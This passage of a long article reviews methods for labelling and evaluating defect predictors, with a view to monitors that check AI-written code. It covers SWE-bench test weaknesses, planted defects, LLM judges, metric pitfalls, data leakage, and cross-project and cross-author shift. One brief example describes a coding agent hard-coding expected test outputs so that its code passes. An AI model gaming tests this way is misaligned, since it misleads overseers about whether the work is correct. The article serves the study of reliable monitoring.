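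Herbold and colleagues, however, found that wrong training labels had no significant effect. *SZZ in the time of Pull Requests* (2022) cites a study in which errors from one SZZ variant significantly reduced accuracy, while errors from the original SZZ and another variant did not. The safest reading is that predictors usually still work when trained on noisy labels, but may miss many more defects than they would with correct ones.

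Wrong labels in the test data distort the measurement itself. Herbold and colleagues give the example of 100 files, of which 25 are defective but 50 are labelled defective. A useless predictor that flags every file would appear to have 50% precision, when its true precision is 25%. So a team that can check only some labels by hand should start with the test set. Herzig and colleagues needed about four minutes per inspection, so one person could check 500 reports in about a week.

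### Passing the tests

Researchers who study AI-written code can avoid much of this investigation by giving a model a task that already has tests. They run the tests on its answer and have a label within minutes. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, does this with real issues from open-source projects and counts an issue as solved if the model's patch passes the tests.

A program can pass its tests and still be wrong. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) warns that weak tests let through plausible but incorrect patches, even in SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks screened by human developers. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests for those tasks and examined 100 AI-written patches that had passed the original tests but failed the new ones. Of these, 47% had logic errors and another 35% were incomplete fixes, which handled the main case but not others.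 Because the sample contains only failures, these percentages don't measure how common such mistakes are among all patches.

Stricter tests can also label correct code defective. In 53 of the 500 tasks, the strengthened tests checked for details specific to the reference solution, which a correct patch that worked differently could lack.

A monitor trained on test results learns to predict what the tests catch. In the shop example, if an agent hard-codes the three expected totals, its code is labelled "good" and the monitor is trained on that hack as an example of honest work. These labelling errors are concentrated in the cases that the tests don't cover, where a monitor would be most useful.

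### Planted defects

Researchers can also break working code on purpose. In mutation, a program makes small mechanical edits, such as replacing `>=` with `>` or deleting a line. Or a language model can rewrite a function to contain a flaw. Either way, the researchers know where the defect is, don't have to wait for anyone to discover it, and can produce as many examples as they need.

The drawback is that the detector may learn to recognize the planter's work. Suppose the training data contain equal numbers of planted and untouched functions. Let $q(x)$ be the share of planted functions with some feature $x$, and $p(x)$ the share of untouched functions with it. For a function with that feature, the best possible score is

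$$s(x) = \frac{q(x)}{q(x) + p(x)}$$

The formula doesn't depend on whether $x$ is related to the defect. If the model that plants the flaws leaves an explanatory comment in 60% of its rewrites, and only 20% of the original functions have one, a comment alone justifies a score of 0.75. In real use, the detector would flag well-commented code.

Testing on planted defects held out of training does not expose the problem if the same planter produced them, because they share the style of the training defects. Defects from a different planter, or real ones, would be a better test. Having the planter rewrite the clean examples without adding a defect also helps, because its style then appears under both labels.

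*SZZBench* shows how easily artificial data acquire such patterns. A rule that always blames the second commit in the history, without looking at any code, was right in 160 of the 279 scenarios. PyDriller, a widely used tool that traces the lines, was right in 161. Higo and colleagues included 26 simple rules in the benchmark so that users could notice these patterns, and anyone who plants defects could do the same.

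Planted defects may also be unlike real ones. About a third of the faulty patches in *SWE-ABS* lacked code for cases they should have handled, and swapping operators in a finished program produces few defects of that kind.

### Language models as judges

A language model can also read a piece of code and decide whether it is defective. Risse and Böhme's agent produced much better labels than SZZ, but it could see the fix. Newly written code has no fix yet, so this result doesn't show that models are ready to judge it. When Risse and Böhme withheld both the fix's description and the lines it changed, the agent's F1 on the newer Linux fixes fell from 0.81 to 0.48, below the original SZZ's 0.56.

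A judge may also miss the same errors as the code's author, especially if both are the same model. If the agent misread the shop's pricing rules, a second copy could misread them in the same way and approve the code. A monitor trained on a judge's verdicts learns to reproduce them, including the wrong ones.

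## Mistakes in testing predictors

Even with correct labels, a badly designed test can make a predictor look much better than it is. In *Software Defect Prediction Using Static Code Metrics*, Gray (2012) found so many faulty tests in earlier studies and in his own first experiments that he suggested going back to work out what researchers really knew.

### One predictor, several scores

Take a system of 1,000 modules, of which 100 are defective. A predictor flags 150 modules, and 50 of those are defective. That gives 50 true positives, 100 false positives, 50 false negatives and 800 true negatives. Precision is 50/150, or 33%, and recall is 50/100, or 50%. Three other common measures combine the counts:

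$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{TP + TN}{TP + FP + FN + TN} = \frac{850}{1000} = 0.85$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN} = \frac{100}{250} = 0.40$$

$$MCC = \frac{TN \cdot TP - FN \cdot FP}{\sqrt{n_{\text{flagged}} \cdot n_{\text{passed}} \cdot n_{\text{defective}} \cdot n_{\text{sound}}}} = \frac{35{,}000}{\sqrt{150 \cdot 850 \cdot 100 \cdot 900}} \approx 0.33$$

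In the last formula, each $n$ is the number of modules in the group it names. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between predicted and true labels. It is 1 for a perfect predictor, 0 for one whose flags are unrelated to the defects, and −1 for one that is always wrong.

| Rule | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The predictor | 85% | 33% | 50% | 0.40 | 0.33 |
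| Flag nothing | 90% | undefined | 0% | 0 | 0 (by convention) |
| Flag everything | 10% | 10% | 100% | 0.18 | 0 (by convention) |
| Flag 150 modules at random | 78% | 10% | 15% | 0.12 | 0 |

The predictor is less accurate than flagging nothing, although it finds half the defects. The models of Kamei and colleagues had the same problem, which is common. Shepperd, Bowes and Hall examined 42 studies in *Researcher Bias* (2014) and found that in over 40% of the data sets, fewer than 20% of the modules were defective.

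F1 has a different weakness, which is that it ignores true negatives. Suppose we delete the 800 sound modules that the predictor correctly passed. It now flags half of the 100 defective modules and all 100 of the remaining sound ones, which is worse than tossing a coin. F1 is still 0.40, but MCC falls to −0.58.

Some studies also compute F1 for the clean modules and report the average of the two. In the original example, F1 is 0.91 for the clean modules, so the average is 0.66. A predictor that flags nothing would average 0.47. A reader who mistakes the average for the F1 for defective modules will think the predictor is far better than it is.

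Researchers have also disagreed about whether to report precision. *Bringing Order Amidst Chaos* (2025) describes advice to omit it when defects are rare, because it is unstable, and to report recall and the false-positive rate instead. In the example, those would be 50% and 11%. Few readers would guess from these figures that two of every three flagged modules have no defects, and Gray argues that omitting precision can mislead.

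The simplest solution is to publish all four counts, so that readers can compute whatever they need. Shepperd, Bowes and Hall had to reconstruct the counts for their analysis, and they dropped five otherwise suitable studies whose counts they couldn't recover. AUC can't replace the counts, because a predictor with a higher AUC may be worse at the threshold a team uses.

### Repeated modules in the NASA data

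NASA released measurements of the modules in several of its software systems, with a record of which had been defective. By the end of 2010, 58 of 208 published defect prediction studies had used these data. *Data Quality* (Shepperd, Song and colleagues, 2012) counted the rows that matched another row in every measurement and in the defect label.

| Data set | Modules | Identical to another module | Share |
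|---|---|---|---|
| PC5 | 17,186 | 15,730 | 92% |
| MC1 | 9,466 | 7,972 | 84% |
| KC1 | 2,107 | 1,070 | 51% |
| JM1 | 10,878 | 2,628 | 24% |
| CM1 | 505 | 26 | 5% |

Researchers usually tested predictors by cross-validation. They split the modules at random into, for example, ten parts, and tested each part with a model trained on the other nine. If a module has one exact duplicate, the duplicate will be in the training data about nine times out of ten, so the predictor can simply repeat the answer it was trained on.

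Let $d$ be the share of test modules with a twin in the training data, and $a$ the accuracy on the others. A predictor that looks up the twins will have a measured accuracy of

$$d + (1 - d)\,a$$

With $d = 0.9$, it would score 95% even if it tossed a coin for every module it had not seen before.

In *The misuse of the NASA metrics data program data sets* (2011), Gray, Bowes and colleagues cleaned 13 of the NASA data sets, which left 6% to 90% fewer recorded values. They warned that most experiments on the NASA data may have reached wrong conclusions, mainly because of the repeated rows. How much the repeated rows inflated the results would vary with the data set and the predictor.

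Duplicates are not always a mistake. Two short functions that each return a stored value are different pieces of code, but their measurements may be identical. Shepperd and colleagues argue that if a team wants to know how well a predictor will do on its own system, where such functions recur, recognizing them is a legitimate success. The same score would overestimate how well the predictor would do on a different system.

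Other problems in the data can't be defended this way. Some modules are recorded as having 1.1 lines of code. In PC5, 1,725 rows had the same measurements as another row but the opposite label, so a predictor that uses only those measurements can't get both rows right. *The Jinx on the NASA software defect data sets* (2016) found more bad data in sets that researchers had already cleaned using published rules.

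In *An empirical study of public data quality problems*, Sun, Li and Sun (2018) found identical rows in 52 of 65 data sets from another popular collection, making up as much as 75% of one set. When they removed duplicates and contradictory rows, the average change in F1 ranged from a 2% fall to a 20% rise, depending on the method. They were predicting defects in one project from data on others, so most identical rows within a project were probably never split between training and test data.

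### Files that barely change

A test can leak answers even without exact duplicates. Training on one release and testing on the next, as Rahman and Devanbu did, is more realistic than random cross-validation, but most files in a new release were also in the old one. In the six open-source Java projects examined in *From Illusion to Insight*, the share was between 79% and 98%, and most of these files kept their label.

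The study tested a rule that doesn't use the code. It gives every old file the label it had in the previous release and labels every new file clean. The table compares this rule with a random forest trained on the text of the files. F1 here is the average over defective and clean files.

| Project | F1, copied labels | F1, random forest | AUC, copied labels | AUC, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
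| Lucene | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Groovy | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Derby | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Camel | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| HBase | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| JRuby | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.85 |

The random forest had a higher AUC than the copying rule in all six projects, but did not have a higher F1 in any of them. The AUC result matters to a team that wants to rank files for review. The AUC comparison is a little unfair to the copying rule, which can give a file only one of two scores, but the forest had probably learned something useful.

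The forest had learned very little about new defects, though. Among Lucene files whose code had changed, its F1 was 0.90 for files that kept their label and 0.24 for files whose label changed. Some of its successes were also accidental. If the forest wrongly flags a clean file during training, and a small edit then introduces a defect, the same flag counts as correct in the test. Excluding these cases, the forest caught none of Lucene's roughly 25 newly defective files.

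Language models had trouble with these files as well. When *From Illusion to Insight* gave several models the edits and the file's old label, the one with the highest F1 (0.70) also missed every newly defective file. A debate among four language models caught 52% of them, but wrongly flagged 29% of the edited files that stayed clean. In Lucene, where about 3% of the edited files that had been clean became defective, that means about 13 correct flags and 250 false ones, a precision of 5%. The debate's overall F1 was 0.51, lower than that of copying old labels, even though copying can't catch any newly defective files.

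### Training on the future

Ordinary cross-validation ignores dates. If a researcher randomly divides five years of changes into groups, a model tested on a change from the first year will have been trained on changes from the fifth. Tan and colleagues argued in 2015 that this makes cross-validation unsuitable for testing predictors of defective changes. For example, a later change can show that a file became troublesome, which nobody could have known when the earlier change was made.

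Most of the results in Kamei and colleagues (2013) come from cross-validation. *A Defect is Being Born* (Robredo, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent just-in-time studies put their training data in date order, but the Prime Video test, also from 2026, still mixed earlier and later changes.

Sorting the changes by date is not enough, because labels change as defects are found. Suppose the online shop's developers make a change in March, and a customer finds the bug in September. In June, that change would still have been labeled clean. A researcher who trains the June predictor with today's labels therefore gives it information that wasn't available until September.

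A more realistic test replays history.

1. Choose a cutoff date, such as June 30. Train only on changes made by then, with the labels as they stood on that day.
2. Set the threshold using the same data.
3. Score the changes made from July to September.
4. Compare the scores with labels collected much later, when most of the defects have come to light.
5. Move the cutoff forward and repeat.

Tests that use whole releases can also include information that wasn't available when the predictions would have been made. The old labels in *From Illusion to Insight* may include defects that developers discovered only after the next release. If so, the copying rule and the predictors trained on the same labels may look somewhat better than they would have been at the time.

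### Baselines that are too easy

A predictor's score means little unless we know what a much simpler method would score. Of the 600 results that Shepperd and colleagues collected from the 42 studies, only five came from a benchmark method such as guessing. The most common values of MCC were between 0.3 and 0.4, similar to the worked example, but many were close to zero and some were negative, which means those predictors did no better than chance.

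A better baseline than chance is the simplest method a team could use instead of the predictor, since no team would review code at random if it could start with the largest changes. For just-in-time prediction, that could be the 2021 model of Zeng and colleagues, which matched much more complex systems using only the amount of code changed. A neural network's predictions can seem to reflect what the code does when they mostly reflect its size. Researchers can check for this by reporting how much the network improves on predictions from size alone.

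Even a sophisticated method can be a weak baseline if nobody has tuned it. Researchers tend to know their own method better than competing ones, so the comparison may partly measure their skill with each method.

### The dispute over research groups

Shepperd, Bowes and Hall investigated why published results varied so much. They computed MCC for all 600 results and sorted the studies into 23 research groups by linking co-authors. They then used analysis of variance, which divides the variation in results among possible causes. The research group accounted for 31% of the variation and the type of classifier for 1.3%, although most of the studies aimed to compare classifiers.

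Tantithamthavorn, McIntosh and colleagues (2016), in *Comments on "Researcher Bias"*, objected that the research groups also differed in the data they used. Thirteen of the 23 groups had used only one family of data sets, and nine of those had used only NASA data, which offer only one family of measurements. When two causes are this closely linked, the analysis attributes most of their shared variation to whichever is entered first, and Shepperd, Bowes and Hall had entered research group first. Taken one at a time, research group and data set each accounted for 31% of the variation.

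To separate the causes, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues looked only at results on data from Eclipse, a programming tool, and found that the choice of measurements mattered more than the research group. Shepperd, Hall and Bowes (2017, *Authors' Reply to "Comments on 'Researcher Bias'"*) replied that the Eclipse data covered only 21% of the results and 7 of the 23 groups. They repeated the analysis on the larger NASA subset, where every study had used the same family of measurements, and found that the research group again mattered far more than the classifier.

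| Results analyzed | Research group | Data set | Measurements | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 600, causes entered together (2014) | 31.0% | 11.2% | 5.2% | 1.3% |
| All 600, one cause at a time (2014) | 31.0% | 31.0% | 12.4% | 8.2% |
| 126 on Eclipse, group and measurements in separate models (2016) | 12.7% | same family | 23.5% | 11–12% |
| 126 on Eclipse, causes entered together (2017) | 3.6% | same family | 17.8% | 2.4% |
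| 351 on NASA (2017) | 21.2% | same family | same family | 4.9% |

(The 2016 analysis used a slightly different measure of each cause's share, so its percentages are not strictly comparable with the others.)

The objection holds for the original 31%, which depends on the order in which the factors were entered. It is weaker against the broader finding, because the research group accounted for at least as much of the variation as the classifier did in every analysis in the table. There are too few Eclipse results to settle whether the group matters apart from the measurements it uses.

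The NASA analysis also does not show that researchers were biased in the usual sense. Shepperd and colleagues concede that the research group is probably a proxy for other factors, such as expertise and preferred methods of analysis. Data preparation could be another. Two versions of the NASA data were in circulation, and the PC2 dataset had 984 duplicated rows in one and 4,621 in the other. Two groups could therefore both report results on PC2 after testing their predictors on rather different data.

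The 2017 reply recommends common reporting standards, joint studies in which an expert runs each method, and blind analysis, in which the analyst doesn't know which results belong to which method. Both sides agree that researchers should use a wider range of data sets and measurements. Until they do, a published score is best read as the result of one team's whole procedure, and another team that borrows only the classifier may get a very different score.

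### Vulnerability detection and PrimeVul

Research on vulnerabilities, which are defects that an attacker can exploit, has had the same problems. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024) introduced PrimeVul, a collection of functions with more accurate labels than earlier collections and a more realistic mix of vulnerable and safe code. The study fine-tuned language models on an older collection, BigVul, and tested them on both. One model with 7 billion parameters had an F1 of 68% on BigVul and 3% on PrimeVul.

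That drop combines several effects. A model can score higher by learning the errors in inaccurate labels, and a model trained on one collection will usually do worse on another. F1 also tends to fall when bad items are rarer, even if the detector is just as good at distinguishing them from good ones. The score on BigVul was clearly a poor guide to the model's performance elsewhere, but the drop doesn't show that the model had lost nearly all its skill.

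PrimeVul also came with stricter measures. One is the share of vulnerable functions a model misses when its threshold is set to flag at most 0.5% of the safe functions. Another is the share of pairs, each a vulnerable function and its repaired version, in which the model classifies both correctly. A model that labels every function vulnerable classifies half of the paired functions correctly but gets no pair right, while a coin toss would get a quarter of the pairs right. Length and style are little help in telling the two versions apart.

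Later in 2024, *Vulnerability Detection in Popular Programming Languages with Language Models* still described low F1 as the main problem with results on PrimeVul. It also suggested that a yes-or-no label may be too simple for this task.

Researchers were still using PrimeVul and its paired measure in 2026. *SecCodePRM* (2026) also tested models on incomplete code from another data set, SVEN. This test resembles the task of a monitor that watches an agent while it writes. General-purpose models did poorly. The open model GPT-oss-120B had fairly high precision but only moderate recall. A 7-billion-parameter model trained for security as part of the study had the best F1 and accuracy.

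This shows that specialized training can make up for a large difference in size. But the general-purpose models received only a prompt, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the study's training method. A similar small model with ordinary training on the same examples would have been a more informative comparison. The results also predate the strongest current models, so the testing methods are likely to stay useful longer than the scores.

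### A checklist for testing a code monitor

A monitor of AI-written code is particularly easy to test badly, because a developer can generate thousands of runs from a few dozen tasks.

1. Keep all attempts at the same task together, in either the training data or the test data. Do the same with near copies. A search for exact duplicates will miss two programs that differ only in their variable names, and coding agents produce many of those.
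2. Test on later work, using only the training labels available at the cutoff date. Include code from a coding model released after that date. If the monitor is itself a language model, use code written after its own training data ended, since it may otherwise have seen the fix.
3. Choose the threshold before looking at the test results.
4. Have people check a random sample of the test labels. Checking only the cases where the monitor disagrees with the label is tempting, but every correction would then count in the monitor's favor.
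5. Compare the monitor with rules that need no understanding of code, such as flagging the largest changes, or flagging every attempt at a task that agents usually fail. A monitor that can't beat the second rule may only have learned which tasks are hard.
6. Include a repaired version of each bad sample, with as little else changed as possible, and count how often the monitor gets both right.
7. Report separate results for cases where the obvious guess is wrong, such as small bad changes to files with a clean record. An average over all changes can hide a complete failure on these.
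8. Publish the four counts, the threshold and the base rate. Give a range for recall as well, because it depends only on the bad items, which are often few. If a monitor catches 40 of 50 bad changes, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%.
9. Spend as much effort tuning the rival monitors as the new one, or ask their developers to do it. Whoever analyzes the results should not know which monitor is which until the analysis is finished.
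10. Record the exact version of the data and every item removed from it, so that another team can repeat the test.

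## Accuracy on new projects, later code and new authors

A predictor can do well in a careful test and still do badly on the code a team gives it next. The usual reason is distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build the predictor and the data it handles in use. Moving to a new project causes such a shift, as does the passage of time, and replacing human programmers with a language model probably does too. Researchers have studied prediction on new projects for almost twenty years, but there is much less evidence about new authors.

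### Training on one project and predicting another

A new project has no record of past defects on which to train a predictor. Cross-project prediction uses data from other projects instead. *Cross-project defect prediction* presents a 2009 experiment by Zimmermann and four colleagues that tested how often this works.

The experiment covered 12 systems: Firefox, the programming tool Eclipse, two Apache projects and eight Microsoft products, including Internet Explorer and SQL Server. Some systems had several versions, or had measurements for both files and larger components, so there were 28 data sets. For each of the 622 valid pairs of data sets, the team trained a predictor on one and tested it on the other. Most of the inputs were measured relative to the amount of code, such as lines added as a share of all lines.

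A pair counted as a success if precision, recall and accuracy were all above 0.75. Only 21 of the 622 pairs (3.4%) succeeded.

Training a predictor on one project and applying it to another could work well in one direction and poorly in the other. A predictor trained on Firefox found 88% of the defective parts of Internet Explorer, with a precision of 76%, but one trained on Internet Explorer found only 4% of the defective parts of Firefox, with a precision of 54%. This happened even though both systems are web browsers, both teams reviewed their code, and the systems were of roughly similar size (3.2 million and 2.3 million lines).

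Zimmermann and his colleagues then ran 375 statistical tests to find out which similarities between projects helped predict defects. Pairs from the same domain had higher accuracy, but did not differ significantly from other pairs in precision or recall. Pairs that shared a programming language had higher accuracy but lower recall. Combinations of characteristics were more useful than single ones for choosing a training project, but there was no simple rule such as "train on another browser".

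The 3.4% figure somewhat overstates how badly predictors transfer between projects, because the threshold for success was high. Zimmermann also lists six predictors that Microsoft researchers had built for use within a single project. Four of the six fell below 0.75 on precision or recall, so they would have failed too. But a recall of 4% would still be a failure under a much lower threshold.

### More defects found, and more false alarms

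Turhan, Menzies and colleagues ran a similar comparison on seven NASA projects in *On the Relative Value of Cross-Company and Within-Company Data for Defect Prediction*. Different contractors had written the projects at different sites, so the researchers treated each project as a separate company. For each project, they trained one simple statistical classifier on 90% of its modules and another on all the modules of the other six projects, then tested both on the project's remaining 10%. They repeated this 20 times, shuffling the data each time.

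They also tested NASA data on software for a washing machine, a dishwasher and a refrigerator, all from one Turkish company.

| Project tested | Training data | Median recall | Median false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven NASA projects | the same project | 75% | 29% |
| Seven NASA projects | the other six projects | 97% | 64% |
| Three Turkish projects | the company's other projects | 88% | 29% |
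| Three Turkish projects | NASA projects | 95% | 65% |

Training the predictor on data from other projects raised recall but roughly doubled the false-positive rate. On two of the NASA projects, the predictor trained this way flagged more than 90% of the defect-free modules. Turhan and colleagues showed the results to five groups of users in the United States and Turkey, and none could accept a false-positive rate as high as 64%.

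Their explanation is that a large mixed collection contains many examples that have little to do with the project at hand. The measurements of a complicated search algorithm, for instance, are a poor guide to whether a simple sum function is defective. They therefore tried selecting the training data:

1. Measure every module in the new project. Nobody needs to know yet which ones are defective.
2. For each of these modules, find the ten modules from other projects whose measurements are closest to its own. If $m_i(s)$ is measurement $i$ of module $s$, the distance between modules $s$ and $t$ is $\sqrt{\sum_i (m_i(s) - m_i(t))^2}$.
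3. Pool the selected modules, remove repeats and train the predictor on what is left.

On MW1, the software for a zero-gravity combustion experiment, this reduced the median false-positive rate from 68% to 33%, but recall also fell, from 90% to 68%. MW1 has 403 modules, about 31 of them defective. At those rates, a predictor run on the whole project would raise about 123 false alarms instead of 253, but would catch 21 defective modules instead of 28.

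Even after selection, borrowed data was not as good as a project's own. In four of the seven NASA projects, models trained on the selected data raised fewer false alarms than models trained on the project's own data, but they found fewer defects or about the same number. In the other three, they found more defects but raised more false alarms.

Later methods of selecting data involve a similar trade-off. In *A Comparison of Similarity Based Instance Selection Methods*, Hosseini and Turhan (2021) tested a faster method that groups similar modules and trains on the best group. Its F1 was consistently but only slightly higher than the ten-neighbor approach's, and the gain came from higher recall. The older approach remained better for teams that care more about precision.

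Turhan and colleagues also found that a team may not need data from other projects for long. In five of the seven NASA projects, a predictor trained on 100 local modules did as well as one trained on more. The other two projects needed 200 and 300 modules. They estimated that 100 modules would take two to four person-months to build and test. They advised starting with selected data from other projects while collecting local data, then switching after a few months. However, the 100 modules were a random sample from finished projects, and the first 100 a team writes may be less typical.

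*Empirical evaluation of the effects of mixed project data* examined 41 projects and found that adding other projects' data to a project's own history improved predictions. The improvement was statistically significant but small, at about a quarter of a standard deviation.

### Twenty-four methods on the same data

By the end of 2015, researchers had proposed dozens of methods for cross-project prediction, and most of their papers reported an improvement. The results were hard to compare because the studies used different data and measures. In *A Comparative Study to Benchmark Cross-project Defect Prediction Approaches*, Herbold, Trautsch and Grabowski (2017) reimplemented 24 of the methods and ran them on 86 software releases from five collections.

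At least one method met the 2009 standard of 0.75 for precision, recall and accuracy on 10 of the 86 releases, but nine of those releases had fewer than 100 files or other units of code. No single method met it on more than four releases. A rule that flags everything also met it on four, because almost all the units in some releases are labeled defective. In one release of the Apache project Xalan, 99% of the units are, so flagging everything gives a precision of 0.99.

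The conclusion was much the same when the criterion for success was lowered to a recall of 0.7 and a precision of 0.5. The best cross-project method then succeeded on about 19 releases, while flagging everything succeeded on 18. Predictors trained and tested on the same release also succeeded on no more than 19, even though cross-validation gave them an advantage.

Newer methods were not reliably better than older ones. The method that ranked first dates from 2009, and the ten-neighbor selection by Turhan and colleagues was close behind. Sixteen of the 24 methods ranked below a random forest trained on all the other projects with no selection or adjustment. (The ranking scores changed in *Correction of "A Comparative Study to Benchmark Cross-project Defect Prediction Approaches"* (2017), so small differences in rank mean little.)

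### When the ranking survives the move

Rahman, Posnett and Devanbu (2012), in *Recalling the "imprecision" of cross-project defect prediction*, judged predictors by how many defects a team would find for a given amount of inspection. By that measure, predictors trained on other projects were competitive with those trained on the project itself.

Both conclusions can be right, because precision and recall depend on a threshold, while a team with a fixed inspection budget needs only a ranking. Suppose a logistic regression uses the natural logarithm of file length with a weight of 1. The predicted odds of a defect, $p/(1-p)$, are then proportional to length. The team uses the model on a project whose programmers spread each statement over several lines, which makes the files four times as long but no riskier. Every file's predicted odds are therefore four times as high.

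| File | Score in the old project | Score of an equally risky file in the new project |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.63 |

The predictor ranks D first and A last in both projects, so a team with time to read only one file would choose D in either. But with a threshold of 0.25, it flags one file in the old project and three in the new one, so it would look much worse to anyone measuring the false-positive rate.

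Scores could also shift downward, which might explain why the Internet Explorer predictor flagged so little of Firefox. The published precision and recall aren't enough to tell whether it ranked the Firefox code accurately.

The top-ranked method in Herbold's benchmark, which Camargo Cruz and Ochimizu proposed in 2009, corrects for this kind of shift. It takes the logarithm of each measurement and adjusts the values so the median is the same in both projects. In the example, this would remove the factor of four and restore the original scores. The correction assumes that a typical file is about equally risky in both projects. If the new project's files are longer because its code is worse, the adjustment hides the added risk.

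*Feature-Oriented Defect Prediction* (Mukelabai, Strüder and colleagues, 2021) also suggests that rankings can stay accurate on new projects. The study predicted which optional features would be defective in 12 projects that use markers in the code to switch features on and off. A model trained on one project had a median AUC of 0.82 on the other eleven, without retraining. That project was a favorable choice, but the median over all choices of training project was still above 0.75. AUC measures only the ranking, so a team would still have to find a suitable threshold for each new project.

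A predictor's ranking of changes by risk doesn't always carry over to another project. In the study by Kamei and colleagues, for example, greater developer experience was associated with lower risk in some projects and higher risk in others. A predictor that has learned the first pattern will put changes in the wrong order in projects with the opposite pattern, and adjusting the threshold can't fix that.

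Cost can also count against cross-project prediction, depending on how one defines it. Herbold (2018), in *Benchmarking cross-project defect prediction approaches with costs metrics*, compared 26 methods and found that treating everything as defective was better on average. A simple calculation shows how that can happen. Let reviewing a module cost 1 and releasing a defective one cost $C$, and assume that a review always finds the defect. Using the predictor is then cheaper than reviewing everything only if

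$$C < \frac{TN + FN}{FN}$$

The right-hand side is the number of reviews the predictor saves for each defect it misses. A predictor that passes 800 sound modules and 50 defective ones saves 850 reviews, or 17 per missed defect. If a released defect costs more than 17 reviews, the team should review every module.

Rahman and colleagues considered a team that can't review everything. Such a team may be better off with an imperfect ranking than with none, even if missed defects are very expensive. Companies whose coding agents produce more code than people can read are in that position, so the favorable result is probably more relevant to them, provided they check the ranking on their own code.

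### Projects that change over time

McIntosh and Kamei showed in 2018 that the characteristics of changes that introduce defects can shift within a single project, and that just-in-time predictors get worse with time.

This can happen in several ways. Suppose the online shop trains a predictor and doesn't retrain it for two years. Meanwhile, its developers split their large files into small ones, which lowers every score that depends on file length. Rescaling the measurements could correct for that. The developers also write thorough tests for the discount code, so its frequent changes, which used to cause defects, now rarely do. The predictor needs new labels to learn this, because rescaling can't correct for a change in how the measurements relate to defects when the measurements themselves look the same as before.

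Online predictors address this by updating as each change arrives. A recent example is KG-Commit, built by Hesamolhokama and colleagues, which maintains a graph that links files, functions, authors and earlier changes, along with the structure of the code and the wording of commit messages. When a developer submits a change, the system updates only the affected part of the graph instead of analyzing the whole project again. This takes about 1.3 seconds per change on an ordinary processor, and the time stays stable as the graph grows.

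Hesamolhokama and colleagues tested KG-Commit on 11 Apache projects, with changes arriving one at a time as they would in use. Its overall AUC was 0.809. On every project, it had a higher F1, averaged over defective and clean changes, than four of the six alternatives. The one-feature model based on the amount of code changed did better than KG-Commit on one project, and another alternative did better on two.

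These results support giving a predictor more information about the project, but they don't show how much updating helps. The other methods went through the same online test, so KG-Commit's advantage over them could come mainly from its richer inputs. Comparing KG-Commit with a copy that stops learning after the first year would measure the effect of updating.

Updating a predictor also has to wait for labels. If a change counts as clean only after 90 days, a company that replaces its coding model every six months would have no changes from each new model labeled clean for the first half of its service.

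### Human and AI authors

A new author could change both the measurements of the code and the kinds of mistakes in it. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* compared 507,044 human-written Python and Java functions from nearly 17,000 open-source projects with versions of the same functions by three language models. The models were DeepSeek-Coder, Qwen2.5-Coder and an early version of ChatGPT, each working from the written description of each function.

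Automated checkers then looked for suspicious patterns in all the code.

| Author | Python functions with a warning | Java functions with a warning | Java functions with a security warning | Most common Java warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 55% | 34% | 3% | too many branches |
| ChatGPT | 39% | 35% | 8% | leftover print statement |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 61% | 70% | 20% | field that could be constant |
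| Qwen2.5-Coder | 62% | 27% | 6% | unused parameter |

In Java, warnings about the human programmers' code tended to be about complicated logic and poor error handling. The models' code was simpler, and warnings about it were more often for unused inputs and leftover debugging code. In Python, nearly half of all the warnings about human code were about using parts of an object that its author had marked as internal. The most common warning for all three models was about an unused input.

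The models also differed from each other at least as much as they differed from people. In Java, Qwen2.5-Coder had the lowest share of functions with warnings and DeepSeek-Coder had by far the highest. Switching from one model to another could therefore change a company's code as much as first replacing human authors did.

A warning means that the code matches a suspicious pattern, and many functions with warnings work correctly, so these percentages are not defect rates in the usual sense. Some of the differences may also come from the setup. DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder received each function's list of inputs along with its description. If the description didn't mention an input, the model might well have left it unused. The models also wrote each function in isolation, whereas a coding agent can read the rest of the project. All three models are now old, so the particular patterns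 may not hold for current ones.

Even so, the comparison shows how a predictor trained on human code could go wrong. The models' functions were about seven lines shorter on average than the human ones. A predictor that associates length with risk would tend to score them as less risky, even though the models' Java functions were at least twice as likely as the human ones to have a security warning. Matching the medians of the two groups would stop the predictor from passing too much of the models' code, but it would not teach the predictor about mistakes that are rare in human code.

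### Moving a detector to a new coding model

This research has not yet established how much accuracy a detector would lose. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* did not train a predictor, and the Prime Video team did not try its features on AI-written code. OpenAI has evaluated its automated reviewer on both human-written and model-written code, but that reviewer is a language model rather than a predictor fitted to a record of human defects. None of this work measures how well a detector built on one model's code performs on code from that model's successor.

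In a fairly simple experiment, researchers could give people and a model the same tasks, label all the code in the same way, and train a predictor on part of the human code. They would then test it on the rest of the human code and on the model's code, without changing the threshold. A second predictor, trained on the model's code, would show how accurate a predictor can be on that code. The same design would work for an old model and its successor.

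Such a test should report both AUC and recall, because the right repair depends on both. If recall falls but AUC doesn't, the detector's ranking is still good and the team mainly needs to set a new threshold. If AUC falls too, the detector needs to be retrained on new examples. An internal-signal monitor would usually need retraining anyway, because a new model's hidden states may represent things differently from the old model's.

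When the code-writing model changes, a team whose detector reads code could adapt the advice from Turhan and colleagues. The team could start with the earlier examples most similar to the new model's code, whoever wrote them, and have people label a random sample of the new code as soon as possible. But a sample of 100 may be too small. In the NASA projects where 100 modules were enough, between 8% and 32% of the modules were defective. If only 5% of a model's changes are bad, a sample of 100 will contain about five bad examples, which is very little to learn from and too few to measure recall with any confidence.

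## Turning scores into alarms: rare events and review effort

The share of a monitor's alarms that are correct depends as much on how rare bad changes are as on the monitor itself.

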